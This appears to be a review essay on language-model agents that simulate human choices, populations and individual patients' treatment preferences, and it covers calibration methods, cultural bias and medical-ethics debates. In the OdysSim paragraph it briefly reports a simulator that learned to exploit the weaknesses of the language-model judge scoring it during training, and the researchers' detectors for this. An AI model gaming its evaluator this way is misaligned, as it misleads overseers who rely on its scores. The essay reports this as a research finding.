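*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared models such as GPT-4o with a large dataset of human decisions. Whether the models were simulating or predicting people's choices, their answers were closer to expected value theory, which always picks the option with the highest average payoff, than people's real choices were. People also tend to assume that others are rational when interpreting their behaviour, and the models' interpretations correlated highly with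 people's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match how people expect each other to act rather than how they do act. A simulation could therefore seem realistic to the people checking it because they also expect others to be more rational than they are.

More recent work finds a shift from human to rational behaviour in only some kinds of task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models became more human-like in tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs. A simulated driver could therefore estimate the chance of a fine rationally and still dislike the risk as much as an ordinary person.

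*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering did better than other models when they could find the best move by analysis alone, but had difficulty working out an opponent's strategy and adapting to it. Binz and colleagues found that training models to reason reduced their match with human choices slightly more than training them to follow instructions did. In *SimBench*, more reasoning hardly changed the scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5, and o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0.

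Reasoning can also make a bad simulation look better to an operator who checks only whether the conversations differ. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 agents with reasoning softened their positions in 93% of negotiations, and no two negotiations followed the same path. Yet the outcomes varied far less than they should have, since real negotiators sometimes settle on poor terms or fail to agree at all.

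### Moving an agent off its default

An operator could start from a base model. This requires no data about the target, but the operator has to accept whatever mixture of people the training text contains. The operator also has to format prompts carefully. When Shapira and colleagues removed the structured ending from their prompts, the probability that base models assigned to the decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%.

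With enough records of human behaviour, an operator can train the model further, as Binz and colleagues did with Centaur. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a base model to simulate people in many situations. Its reactions in tau-bench, the customer-service test, nearly matched those of real users, although it had not trained on that test. But when another language model judged its answers during training, the simulator learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and the researchers had to build detectors for this.

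Other methods leave the model unchanged and add information about the target to the prompt. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) drew on a survey that had measured 21 traits in 1,000 Americans, including altruism, patience and risk aversion, with real money at stake. Each of 1,000 agents received one person's measurements and then played the ultimatum game. Responders refused more unfair offers than they did without the measurements, when they accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins out of 100. For the three models tested, the best version of the prompt reduced the gap between simulated and human behaviour by 58 to 69% for responders, but by only 14 to 33% for proposers. A responder only has to judge an offer, whereas a proposer has to anticipate someone else's reaction, which the traits do not describe.

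The operator needs these measurements for people like those in the target population, but does not need to know in advance how they play the game. Kitadai and colleagues took the traits and the game results from different groups, so they could not check whether each agent played like the person whose traits it was given. They still needed results from human players to discover that Gemini matched responders better with six traits than with all 21.

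Naming a bias and asking the agent to show it is less demanding. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, tested this with status quo bias, the tendency to stay with what one already has. In a chatbot experiment with 1,100 people, 70% of participants chose a prestigious college when they already worked there, compared with 53% when they worked at the other college on offer. They then gave GPT models each participant's demographic data and earlier conversation, and instructed the models either to be a participant, to answer naturally as a human, or to be highly susceptible to biases.

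Pilli and Nallur report that GPT-4.1 reproduced the human pattern with the first two instructions, but that the third produced bias even in an investment task where people had shown none. However, their own figures show that people strongly preferred what they had, since 74% kept a moderate-risk investment they already held and only 22% chose it when they held a high-risk one. Pilli and Nallur instead compared the 74% with the 78% who kept the high-risk investment, and treated the small difference as an absence of bias. It is therefore unclear which instruction worked best. Anyone using this method needs to measure correctly how strong the bias is in the target population. Replacing participants' replies with random text barely reduced the accuracy of the predictions, so the method also did little to represent individuals.

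*CityReal*, by Bougie, Ye and Watanabe (2026) of the company Woven by Toyota, automates the search for the right instructions. It simulates 3,000 residents of Tokyo and compares their behaviour with statistics on the real population. One language model looks at the differences and proposes a change for some group, such as a weaker preference for walking. Another writes the change into those agents' prompts as a tendency, without exact times or words like "always". The program runs the simulation again and continues from the more promising changes. If $\delta_k$ is the gap between simulation and reality on statistic $k$, the search tries to reduce

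$$\left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\delta_k(\text{after})}{\delta_k(\text{before})}\right)^{1/K},$$

with penalties if the agents become too similar or start neglecting sleep, food or health. Reducing one of two gaps to a quarter while leaving the other unchanged gives 0.5. The program searches with 500 agents and then copies the instructions to others with similar personas.

With these adjustments, the divergence from how people really spend their time fell from 0.066 to 0.0016, where 0 is a perfect match. For means of transport, it fell from 0.058 to 0.0021. These numbers mainly show that the search did what it was designed to do. In a separate test, the full system predicted people's well-being about as well as a conventional statistical program trained on real activity data.

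*CityReal* needs more knowledge of its target than the other prompting methods because it relies on detailed personas and reliable statistics on the behaviour in question. Bougie and colleagues warn that totals can hide errors about minorities, and that the instructions may not transfer to another city. The transport office could calibrate its simulated residents to last year's traffic, but it has no statistics on how real residents respond to a charge that does not exist yet, so the agents' response to the charge may still follow the model's default.

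## A chosen population: which people, and how they are defined

An agent calibrated to the residents of Tokyo may be wrong about people elsewhere, so an operator who asks for "human" behaviour has to specify which humans. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) raised this problem with research that compared language models with "humans" in general. They gave OpenAI's GPT the questions of the World Values Survey, which covers representative samples of adults around the world. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and among the furthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

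For each nation, Atari and colleagues calculated how strongly people's average answers correlated with GPT's. Across the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, GPT's answers were less similar to people's in more distant nations, with a correlation of -0.70 between distance and similarity. They call this a WEIRD bias, after the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies that most psychology has studied. They think it comes from the training text, most of which was written by people in these societies, largely in English.

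They also gave GPT sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two belong together. People in WEIRD societies more often pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because the two are used together. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When asked how an average person would complete the sentence "I am...", GPT mostly listed personal characteristics, as people in WEIRD societies do, and mentioned family and social roles less often. So an operator who asks for an average human may get responses typical of Westerners.

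These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old. They also fit a simpler explanation based on wealth and development, since GPT's resemblance to a nation correlated at 0.85 with both the nation's income per person and its score on the United Nations' human development index, more strongly than with cultural distance.

*Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compared GPT-4 agents with people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on sustainability, financial literacy and women's participation in the labour force. On average, the agents' answers were reasonably similar to people's in all three countries, but across the full set of questions the correlation tended to be weaker in the two Gulf states. The agents were also more progressive and more financially literate than real people, though the gap was smaller in the Gulf states. Both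 findings can hold because correlation measures whether agents and people give higher and lower answers to the same questions, while a progressive bias shifts the general level of the answers. A ministry estimating how many people support a policy on women's employment needs that level to be right.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same traits. On questions from the American General Social Survey, the best models only equalled the table, at about 59% correct. On the World Values Survey, with people from 63 countries, models that gave a single answer were right 17 to 25% of the time, compared with 39% for the table. A model given someone's country can therefore still use that information less well than a table does.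 The World Values Survey has longer answer scales, which make an exact match harder for both the models and the table, and these totals don't show whether the models did worse for Ethiopians than for Germans.

Even "Western" is too broad to describe a model's default. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reports that leading models' answers on confidence in government, immigration and national pride were closer to Canadians' answers than to Americans'. When told to answer as Americans, the models usually shifted in that direction but still leaned Canadian overall.

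A model can also resemble a population by accident. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) corrected for the order and labels of the answer options and found that 39 models then tended to spread their answers evenly across the options. Such a model will seem to resemble any evenly divided group. If one country splits 50 to 50 on a question and another 80 to 20, the model matches the first without having learned anything about it.

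### How far populations differ

Populations can differ far more than Canadians and Americans do. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) lists both offers and refusals from ultimatum games in fifteen small-scale societies. The table gives some of the results.

| Group | Mean offer | Offers refused | Offers of 20% or less refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
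| Hadza, small camps, Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 | 5 of 16 |
| Tsimané, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Hadza, big camp, Tanzania | 40% | 5 of 26 | 4 of 5 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 8 |

Some of the groups are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But players often behaved in the game much as they did in daily life. Aché hunters leave their catch at the edge of the camp, often claiming to have found nothing, for others to collect and share out. Nearly all Aché players offered more than 40%. The Hadza also share meat, but many hunters do so reluctantly, because they fear gossip and exclusion if they don't. Hadza players made low offers and often refused the low offers they received.

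The Au and Gnau refused offers of more than half about as often as low ones. In their societies, a large gift puts the recipient in a subordinate position and obliges them to repay it whenever the giver chooses. An agent calibrated to students would accept every generous offer, so adjusting its tolerance of low offers would not make it play like the Gnau.

Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people rely on markets and how much they gain from working together. The two rankings explained 68% of the variation in mean offers, though this figure is approximate because there were so few societies. A player's sex, age and relative wealth were not significantly related to their offer. A persona prompt that lists only such traits would therefore leave out the features of the player's society that seem to have mattered most.

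### Boundary, date, attributes and weights

To specify a population, an operator has to decide who belongs to it and at what date, which attributes describe its members, and how much weight each group gets. "The Hadza" is too imprecise, since players in the big camp offered much more than those in the small camps. The test collection *SimBench* sometimes defines a population very precisely. For one dataset, Hu and colleagues tell the model "You are an Amazon Mechanical Turk worker based in the United States", meaning someone who does small paid tasks on a website. These workers are an unusual sample of humanity, but the prompt does identify the people who gave the answers.

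The date matters because opinions change, and a language model learns from text written over many years. If the transport office wants to know what residents think of the congestion charge after a year of paying it, answers given before the charge began describe a different population, even if the residents are the same people.

The choice of attributes often depends on what a survey happened to record. *Necessary for What?* (2026), a study of two American surveys, notes that the surveys kept only the first ethnic origin a person mentioned and one religious affiliation. Someone with a Mexican parent and an Irish parent is placed in only one of those categories, so an operator cannot use these data to check an agent meant to be both.

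The weights determine how the groups add up. If a share $w_g$ of the population belongs to group $g$, and a share $p_g$ of that group supports a policy, total support is

$$p = \sum_g w_g\, p_g, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1 .$$

Suppose 30% of regular drivers and 60% of everyone else support the congestion charge. The office could count all adult residents or only the people who travel into the centre on a weekday.

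| | Support for the charge | Share of adult residents | Share of weekday travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular drivers | 30% | 25% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| **Total support** | | **52.5%** | **45%** |

Most residents support the charge and most travellers do not, even though each group's opinion is the same in both columns. The office could not determine which column to use by improving the simulated drivers.

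A simulation can have the wrong weights, the wrong answers or both. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) makes this distinction for simulated customers, who may be the wrong people or may be the right people with the wrong responses. If $\hat w_g$ and $\hat p_g$ are the simulation's figures, its total error is

$$\sum_g \hat w_g \hat p_g - \sum_g w_g p_g = \sum_g (\hat w_g - w_g)\, p_g + \sum_g \hat w_g\, (\hat p_g - p_g) .$$

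The first sum is the error from the weights, which the office can often correct with a census or traffic count. The second is the error from the answers, which the office can correct only with data on what people in each group think.

Errors in the answers can also cancel out. If the simulation puts support at 15% among drivers and 65% among everyone else, it is wrong about both groups, but its total for residents is still correct at 52.5%. An office that checks only this total will trust the simulation and then use it for weekday travellers, where it gives 40% instead of 45%.

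### One person, many groups

Everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose a 68-year-old woman lives in the city centre and drives to work. Support for the charge might be 55% among women, 40% among people over 65, 65% among residents of the centre and 30% among people who drive to work. All four figures can be correct, but each gives a different probability that she supports the charge. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.

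Surveys have less data on narrower groups, which limits the natural response of using the narrowest one, women over 65 who live in the centre and drive to work. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 possible combinations, so a survey of 1,000 people must leave some of them empty and will have only one or two people in many others. With enough attributes, the woman is the only member of her group, and researchers can learn the group's opinion only by asking her.

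Chen and colleagues' lookup table starts with people who share a detailed set of traits, moves to a broader group if there is no match, and finally falls back on everyone who answered the question. The researchers also tried logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates how much each trait contributes to the answer. It was right 62% of the time on the American questions, more often than the table or any of the four language models.

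Adding up each trait's separate contribution can fail when traits interact, for example if older people generally dislike the charge but older residents of the centre welcome the quiet. Language models also have trouble with such combinations. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) gave six models the profiles of 978 survey respondents. The models' errors varied between combinations of traits in ways that testing one trait at a time would have missed.

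The reference class problem matters less when estimating total support. If all the figures are correct, the office gets the same total whether it divides residents by age or by how they travel. A model's figures may not be consistent, but the office can check. It can ask the model for support among drivers and non-drivers, then among younger and older people, and combine each pair using census weights. If the totals differ, at least one pair is wrong, but both could be wrong even if the totals match.

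### When the overall average is a better guess

Describing a group to a model can give a less accurate answer than the overall result would, although operators usually do it to get a more accurate one. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) asked three leading models to answer as members of groups that differed in sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Ratto then compared their answers with those of the real groups in ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models were less accurate than a rule that gives every group the survey's average answer.

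The overall survey result can predict a group's answer better than a model simulating that group, because real groups are often similar. If 52% of one group and 48% of another agree with a statement, the average of 50% is only 2 points off for each. A model that gets the direction of the difference right but estimates 65% and 35% is off by 13. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures how accurately the overall result predicts a group's answer. On opinion questions from the General Social Survey, the overall result was about as accurate as interviewing 36 members of the group. In a set of recent polls, it was only as accurate as 11 interviews for supporters of different political parties, who disagree more.

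Models can sometimes improve on the overall average if they are given it first. Given the overall result, Qwen3.8-27B produced estimates for the party groups that were as accurate as those from 20 interviews, although the three smallest open models did worse than if they had repeated the number. Ratto's finding therefore doesn't rule out that models have some information about groups, but it does mean that an operator who uses persona prompts to describe groups should first check whether the prompts give better estimates than the overall average.

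Models in Ratto's study were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The Pew test partly supports this pattern, since Smith reports especially large errors for Black adults, but also for Republicans. On some questions about access to services, the models erased real differences between groups. A transport office using such agents might conclude that poorer residents can reach a bus stop as easily as everyone else, and so overlook the people who would find the charge hardest to avoid.

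On other questions, the models exaggerated the differences. They rarely identified which groups differed most, and sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. An operator therefore can't apply one fixed correction, such as halving every difference.

Chen and colleagues measured the exaggeration by how much of the variation in answers a trait explains. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. Larger models were no better. When Chen and colleagues used the simulations to find the group in which an attitude was most common, they got the wrong group in 50 to 72% of cases. This test is hard when several groups are nearly level, but companies often use simulated customers for this purpose.

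### Synthetic Cultural Agents

González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, in *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, tried to overcome the WEIRD bias by giving a model more information about a society. They call the resulting agents Synthetic Cultural Agents. Their program searched the web for the characteristics of a society, such as the Hadza, and selected the most relevant passages. Claude 3 Opus turned these into a profile covering daily life, kinship, the economy, politics and values. The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 the profile and instructed it to answer as a representative member of the society.

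Researchers built agents for six societies: the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimané, Aché, Orma and Yanomami. They asked each agent which shares it would offer and which it would accept in the ultimatum game, testing each share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten and repeating each question 100 times. Henrich and colleagues found that the way a society is organised predicts offers better than a player's age or sex does. The approach suits this finding because an agent's profile can describe how its society is organised.

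The profiles changed the agents' behaviour, partly bringing it closer to that of the real players. Hadza agents refused low offers more often than Tsimané and Machiguenga agents, as real Hadza players did. In the dictator game, the Machiguenga agent was willing to give nothing in 20 of 100 trials and the Aché agent in 3, while GPT-3.5 without a profile was never willing to give nothing.

The levels were much less accurate. Most of the agents agreed most often to offer 60%, whereas real Machiguenga players most often offered 15 or 25%. The agents also refused too many offers, even though the real Tsimané and Aché players had refused none. González Bonorino and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance, and propose using the agents to test instructions and form hypotheses before fieldwork. The results support those uses better than they support estimating how much the Machiguenga would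 offer.

They are weakest for the Yanomami, whom nobody appears to have tested in these games. As a dictator, the Yanomami agent agreed to only 4 of 1,100 proposed divisions. González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the Yanomami may see exchange as creating unwanted obligations. The format of the questions is at least as plausible an explanation, because the agent could refuse each division separately, whereas a real dictator has to choose one, even if it is to keep everything. An operator with human data might have noticed this problem sooner, but the method is most useful where no such data exist.

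Even in the successful comparisons, the models may have partly recalled the human results, which were published long before the models were trained. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend building a profile of an unstudied population and recording the agent's choices before anyone runs the experiment in the field. Each society is also represented by only one agent. Its 100 repetitions vary because the model draws its words at random, so they can't reproduce real differences within a society, such as those between the Hadza camps.

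### Descriptions by outsiders

González Bonorino and colleagues also point out that people from WEIRD societies wrote most of the available text about the profiled societies, in places such as Wikipedia and *National Geographic*. One search for the Hadza returned a blog post that called their way of life "Depression-Proof". An agent built from profiles based on such sources may behave as Western readers expect a Hadza person to behave.

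Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to demographic prompts in general. People rarely state their race, gender or disability when they write about something else, so a prompt that names one of these identities tends to draw on text by outsiders, and the model's answers resemble what others think the group would say. They also object that models give similar answers each time, which erases the differences within a group. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists their work among several studies that found flattened or caricatured groups. As in the Pew study, a model can erase differences within groups while exaggerating the differences between them.

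Models can also rate a group more harshly than the average person does. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups, such as Black transgender women and white heterosexual men. The models rated historically marginalised groups more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. The study tested how models rate groups rather than how they answer as members, so it supports only part of Wang and colleagues' objection. But it is a reason to worry about what a model will add when a persona prompt contains little more than a group's name.

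The main reply is that these faults lie in the data and better data could correct them. Park and colleagues' simulations of people's attitudes were more accurate when they used interviews and survey answers from those same people. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) trained models on World Values Survey data to match how whole groups answer. Chen and colleagues note that this improved predictions for groups but that the models still generalised poorly. For small-scale societies, González Bonorino and colleagues suggest using songs and stories that ethnographers have collected, or asking members directly about things other than their choices in the games.

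Better data would address Wang and colleagues' first complaint fairly well, because the answers would come from the group's members instead of an outsider's guess. It would not be enough to address the second, because a single agent per society cannot reproduce the differences among its members, however good its sources are. The operator needs records from many members, including those who disagree with the majority, and has to keep their differences in the simulation. This is hardest for small groups. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of the field, says that small groups and transfers between cultures each need their own evaluation, so success with a large national sample is not enough.

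Data also can't settle where a population's boundary lies. Interviews in every Hadza camp would show how much the camps differ, but someone would still have to decide whether to simulate one population or several. Some critics want the people concerned to take part in that decision.

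## One person as the target: agents that stand in for someone

When the target is one person, nobody has to define a population or decide how to weight its groups. Mistakes can matter more, though, because an agent that stands in for someone may help decide whether that person lives. A transport office, by contrast, will hardly notice if one simulated resident in a thousand is wrong.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a patient called S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stops at home. She survives with severe brain damage. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, with no sign of awareness, and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. Her doctors and family discuss whether to continue. S left no advance directive, a document stating what treatment a person would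 want if they could no longer decide, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

### Substituted judgment and best interests

The family could try to decide as S would have decided, a rule called substituted judgment. An agent built to help them do this would have S herself as its target, including any unusual beliefs she held. The family could instead choose what would benefit her most, judged by what a reasonable person would want in her situation. Under this rule, called the best interests standard, the agent's target would be an ideal. If S believed that life must be preserved at any cost, substituted judgment would favour continuing the treatment, while the best interests standard might favour ending it.

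*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes how medical ethics usually ranks the standards for making decisions for patients who can't decide for themselves. Doctors should follow the patient's explicit instructions if there are any. Otherwise the surrogate, usually a relative, should infer what the patient would have wanted from their values and earlier choices. Decisions should rest on the patient's best interests only if the patient was never able to decide, or left no evidence of their values.

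Relatives are not very good at predicting what a person would want. Funer and Hempeler cite a review of studies that asked people and their relatives the same hypothetical questions, and the relatives misjudged the person's wishes about a third of the time. Earp and colleagues call relatives' accuracy only slightly better than chance. That seems too harsh for treatment decisions if relatives were right two thirds of the time, although they did little better than a coin toss in one study of whether patients would agree to take part in research.

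### Predicting from similar patients or from the patient's own words

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey a large sample of people about their age, sex, religion and other characteristics, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an unconscious patient with similar characteristics would choose. Rid and Wendler considered using the estimate to start a discussion, or as a default that relatives could overrule. In the strongest version, doctors would follow the estimate unless there were compelling reasons to think it contradicted the patient's values.

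The reference class problem is severe for this predictor. If 70% of women like S would refuse further treatment, it will predict refusal for all of them and be wrong about the other 30%.

Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, therefore propose a personalised predictor: a language model trained further on text by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records and answers to medical questionnaires. It would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to make the decision, and how certain they would be. It might predict that S would very likely want to continue, even if most similar women would not.

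Nobody has yet fully built and tested this system. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), which supports the idea, cites a prototype by Starke and colleagues that uses other machine-learning methods. The prototype's accuracy reached up to 70.6%, at least as good as typical estimates for relatives. The paper also cites Park and colleagues' simulations of American adults as a reason to hope for about 85%. But that figure is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, and the simulations based on interviews got only about 69% of the answers right. The survey questions were not about medical treatment, so neither the 85% nor the 69% shows how well a model would predict S's decision.

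### The autonomy argument

The argument for the personalised predictor has four premises:

1. When patients can no longer decide, respecting the autonomy they once had means choosing what they would have chosen.
2. That choice should rest on the patient's own values and reasons, and not just on what similar people want.
3. A model trained on the patient's own words draws on those values and reasons, while a model trained on demographic data does not.
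4. The personalised model can predict the patient's choice at least as well as relatives can.
5. Doctors and relatives who consult it therefore respect the patient's former autonomy better than if they consulted the demographic model or relied on relatives alone.

Earp and colleagues do not fully commit to the second premise. They say that even if it is a good objection to Rid and Wendler's predictor, it has less force against their own.

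The philosopher Marco Annoni rejects the first premise, because a correct prediction of what someone wants is not a decision by that person. Funer and Hempeler make a similar point using Buchanan and Brock's argument that an advance directive is an act of will as well as evidence of a preference. Similarly, if a friend correctly guesses who should inherit your house, you still haven't left it to anyone. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who support the predictor, agree in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025) that autonomy is more than getting what one prefers, but reply that respect for it comes in degrees.

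*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024), a survey of German doctors, helps to explain the disagreement. If autonomy means making your own decisions, neither a predictor nor a relative can restore it to an unconscious patient. If it means that what happens to you fits your own preferences, better predictions help. Annoni's objection is therefore a good reason to prefer an advance directive to a prediction, but S has no directive.

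Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may be useful in such cases, but want at least as much effort to go into helping people write directives. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of such efforts have had little success. The two aims are compatible, because a predictor could draft a directive while the person is still well. Once the person had corrected and approved it, the directive would state their own decision.

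Other critics say that a machine cannot appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that we don't demand this understanding from relatives. If a grandfather has said that he wants no treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can respect his wish without knowing his reasons.

The fourth premise is hard to test, because nobody can ask S whether a prediction is right. Even patients who recover may have changed their minds. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors and relatives on people who can still decide, by comparing their predictions with those people's choices in hypothetical cases. This would show which predicts hypothetical answers better, though people may choose differently when they are actually ill.

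### Are personalised predictors unhelpful or unnecessary?

A month after these replies appeared, Marchegiani (2026) attacked the third premise in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. The paper argues that if a patient's records contain evidence of what they would want, doctors and relatives should read it directly, because training a model on it removes the context. If the records contain no such evidence, the model will still produce an answer, and will have to base it on patterns in other people's writing. It would then be doing the same as Rid and Wendler's predictor, but its answer would appear specific to the patient.

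Marchegiani imagines Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. A month earlier, she had told a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". A personalised model might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from what she told her friend.

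Marchegiani therefore proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search Alice's records and show relevant statements word for word, with their dates and sources. It might return an email in which she says she wouldn't want to live on machines, and a message in which she says she doesn't want to leave her children alone. Her family and doctors would have to weigh these statements against each other.

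This is a strong objection when the records contain a clear statement or nothing relevant at all. Between these extremes, a patient may have left many weak clues. Suppose that refusing and accepting life support initially seem equally likely, and that a model finds ten remarks, each 1.3 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse. If the remarks are independent, the odds of refusal become

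$$1.3^{10} \approx 13.8,$$

or a probability of about 93%. No single remark would have told the family much. The remarks might not be independent, since ten complaints about one hospital visit are worth little more than one, but judging this is also hard for relatives.

Park and colleagues' results suggest that models can use such clues, because interviews made the models' predictions of survey answers more accurate. Marchegiani objects that this study put the interview in the prompt, whereas Earp and colleagues would train the model on the patient's records. That is a good reason to doubt the training method, but not every kind of personalised prediction. A model that reads the records could quote the passages that support its prediction and decline to answer when it finds none. But the interviews did not improve predictions in the economic games, so a model that predicts someone's attitudes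 well may still predict their decisions badly.

In another version of the case, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. She had recently told a friend that she doubted this, but kept repeating the church's view to her family because she feared their judgement. Marchegiani expects a trained model to reproduce the view Alice expressed most often. Adding dates to the training text might help the model detect the change, but it would still have to infer that Alice was hiding her doubts. The retriever would find both views, but it would also reveal her doubts to her family. Marchegiani recognises this privacy risk and suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

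### What patients would say and what they would endorse

The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether a predictor should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one most consistent with their values. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues favour the choice that fits the patient's values. Their example is someone with a morbid fear of needles who would have refused an intravenous drug. They think doctors should still give the drug if it fits the patient's deeper preferences.

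This answer changes how researchers would have to test the predictor. A patient might have refused injections for twenty years out of fear, but often written that they want to live to see their children grow up. A model that copies the patient would predict another refusal, while a model of the patient's values would recommend the drug. If researchers compare both models with what such patients say when asked, the first will seem accurate and the second will seem wrong. An accuracy of 70.6% on such a test is therefore evidence about what people would say, and about what they would endorse only where the two agree, as Earp and colleagues expect in most cases.

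Aiming at values also brings back the difficulties of preference purification, because someone has to decide which of the patient's attitudes are mistakes. The fear of needles is an easy case, since few people who have it think it is a good reason to die. Alice's horror of being hooked to a machine is harder to classify, because it could be a passing fear that she would overcome, as some paralysed people do, or a considered judgement about what makes life worth living. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* describes Brudney's proposal to weight a patient's hypothetical refusal by how authentic their values were. Two patients who would both refuse a blood transfusion might then receive different treatment. A model that judged authenticity would have great power over patients, and nobody could check its judgements against a record of what they chose.

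The safest starting point is what the patient would have said. Doctors would have good reason to depart from that answer if the patient's own words supported correcting it, for example if the patient had told a nurse that they were ashamed of their fear and wished someone would help them past it. If the records contain no such support, the agent could report both the patient's likely answer and the corrected one, and explain why they differ. This approach is less demanding than full-information accounts, which rely on a perfectly informed self who might want things the real patient would not recognise as their own.

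People also change their minds. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, discuss Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure who refused a transplant although she understood that she would probably die within months, and who insisted that she would not reconsider. The case closely follows a real one from 2008. An agent that perfectly copied the real Hannah at 12 would have refused the transplant, but she later accepted it, and at 18 she said she was glad she had.

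Hannah's gratitude at 18 doesn't settle whether the agent should have represented her 18-year-old self, because it depended on her having had the transplant. If she had died without it, there would have been no later self to agree or disagree. Some treatments may also change people in ways that make them approve of the treatment, in which case a correct prediction of approval is weak evidence that the treatment was right. Wilkinson and colleagues mention such self-reinforcing preferences among the problems for a predictor for children. Other ethicists say that people, including adolescents, have a right to make well-considered decisions that they later regret.

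Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a child's predicted future preferences cannot support substituted judgment as an adult's earlier preferences can, though they may help show what is in the child's best interests. The distinction between preferences someone has held and predicted ones is also useful for adults. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life wishes stayed stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. If Alice had clearly begun to reject her church's teaching, substituted judgment should take her doubts into account, because she already had them. An agent that predicts how her beliefs would have developed over another ten years would be representing views she never held.

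### Representing people in a group decision

Unlike S, most people can speak for themselves, but they don't have time to take part in every public debate that affects them. Some researchers want to give each person an agent that would take part for them.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a good digital representative by the outcome of the group's decision. The agent doesn't need to use the same words as the person, as long as the group ends up with a result that is equally good for its members. Let $\pi^*$ be how the people would behave, $\tilde\pi$ how the group behaves when agents replace some or all of them, and $\tau$ the procedure that turns their contributions into an outcome $\omega$. If $Q(\omega)$ lists how much each participant values the outcome, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference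 between two such lists, the agents' error is

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\; \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*\!,\,\tau}\,[Q(\omega)],\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi,\,\tau}\,[Q(\omega)]\Big).$$

The maximum means that the agents have to do well under every procedure and set of values considered. Jarrett and colleagues argue that copying each person's statements is both too strict and too lenient a test, because it penalises harmless differences in style but may overlook small errors that grow as a discussion continues.

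Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea with records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, and a language model acting as mediator drafted a statement that the group might agree on. The participants then criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write each person's criticism from the question, the person's opinion and the draft. They tested these agents on people and questions outside the training data.

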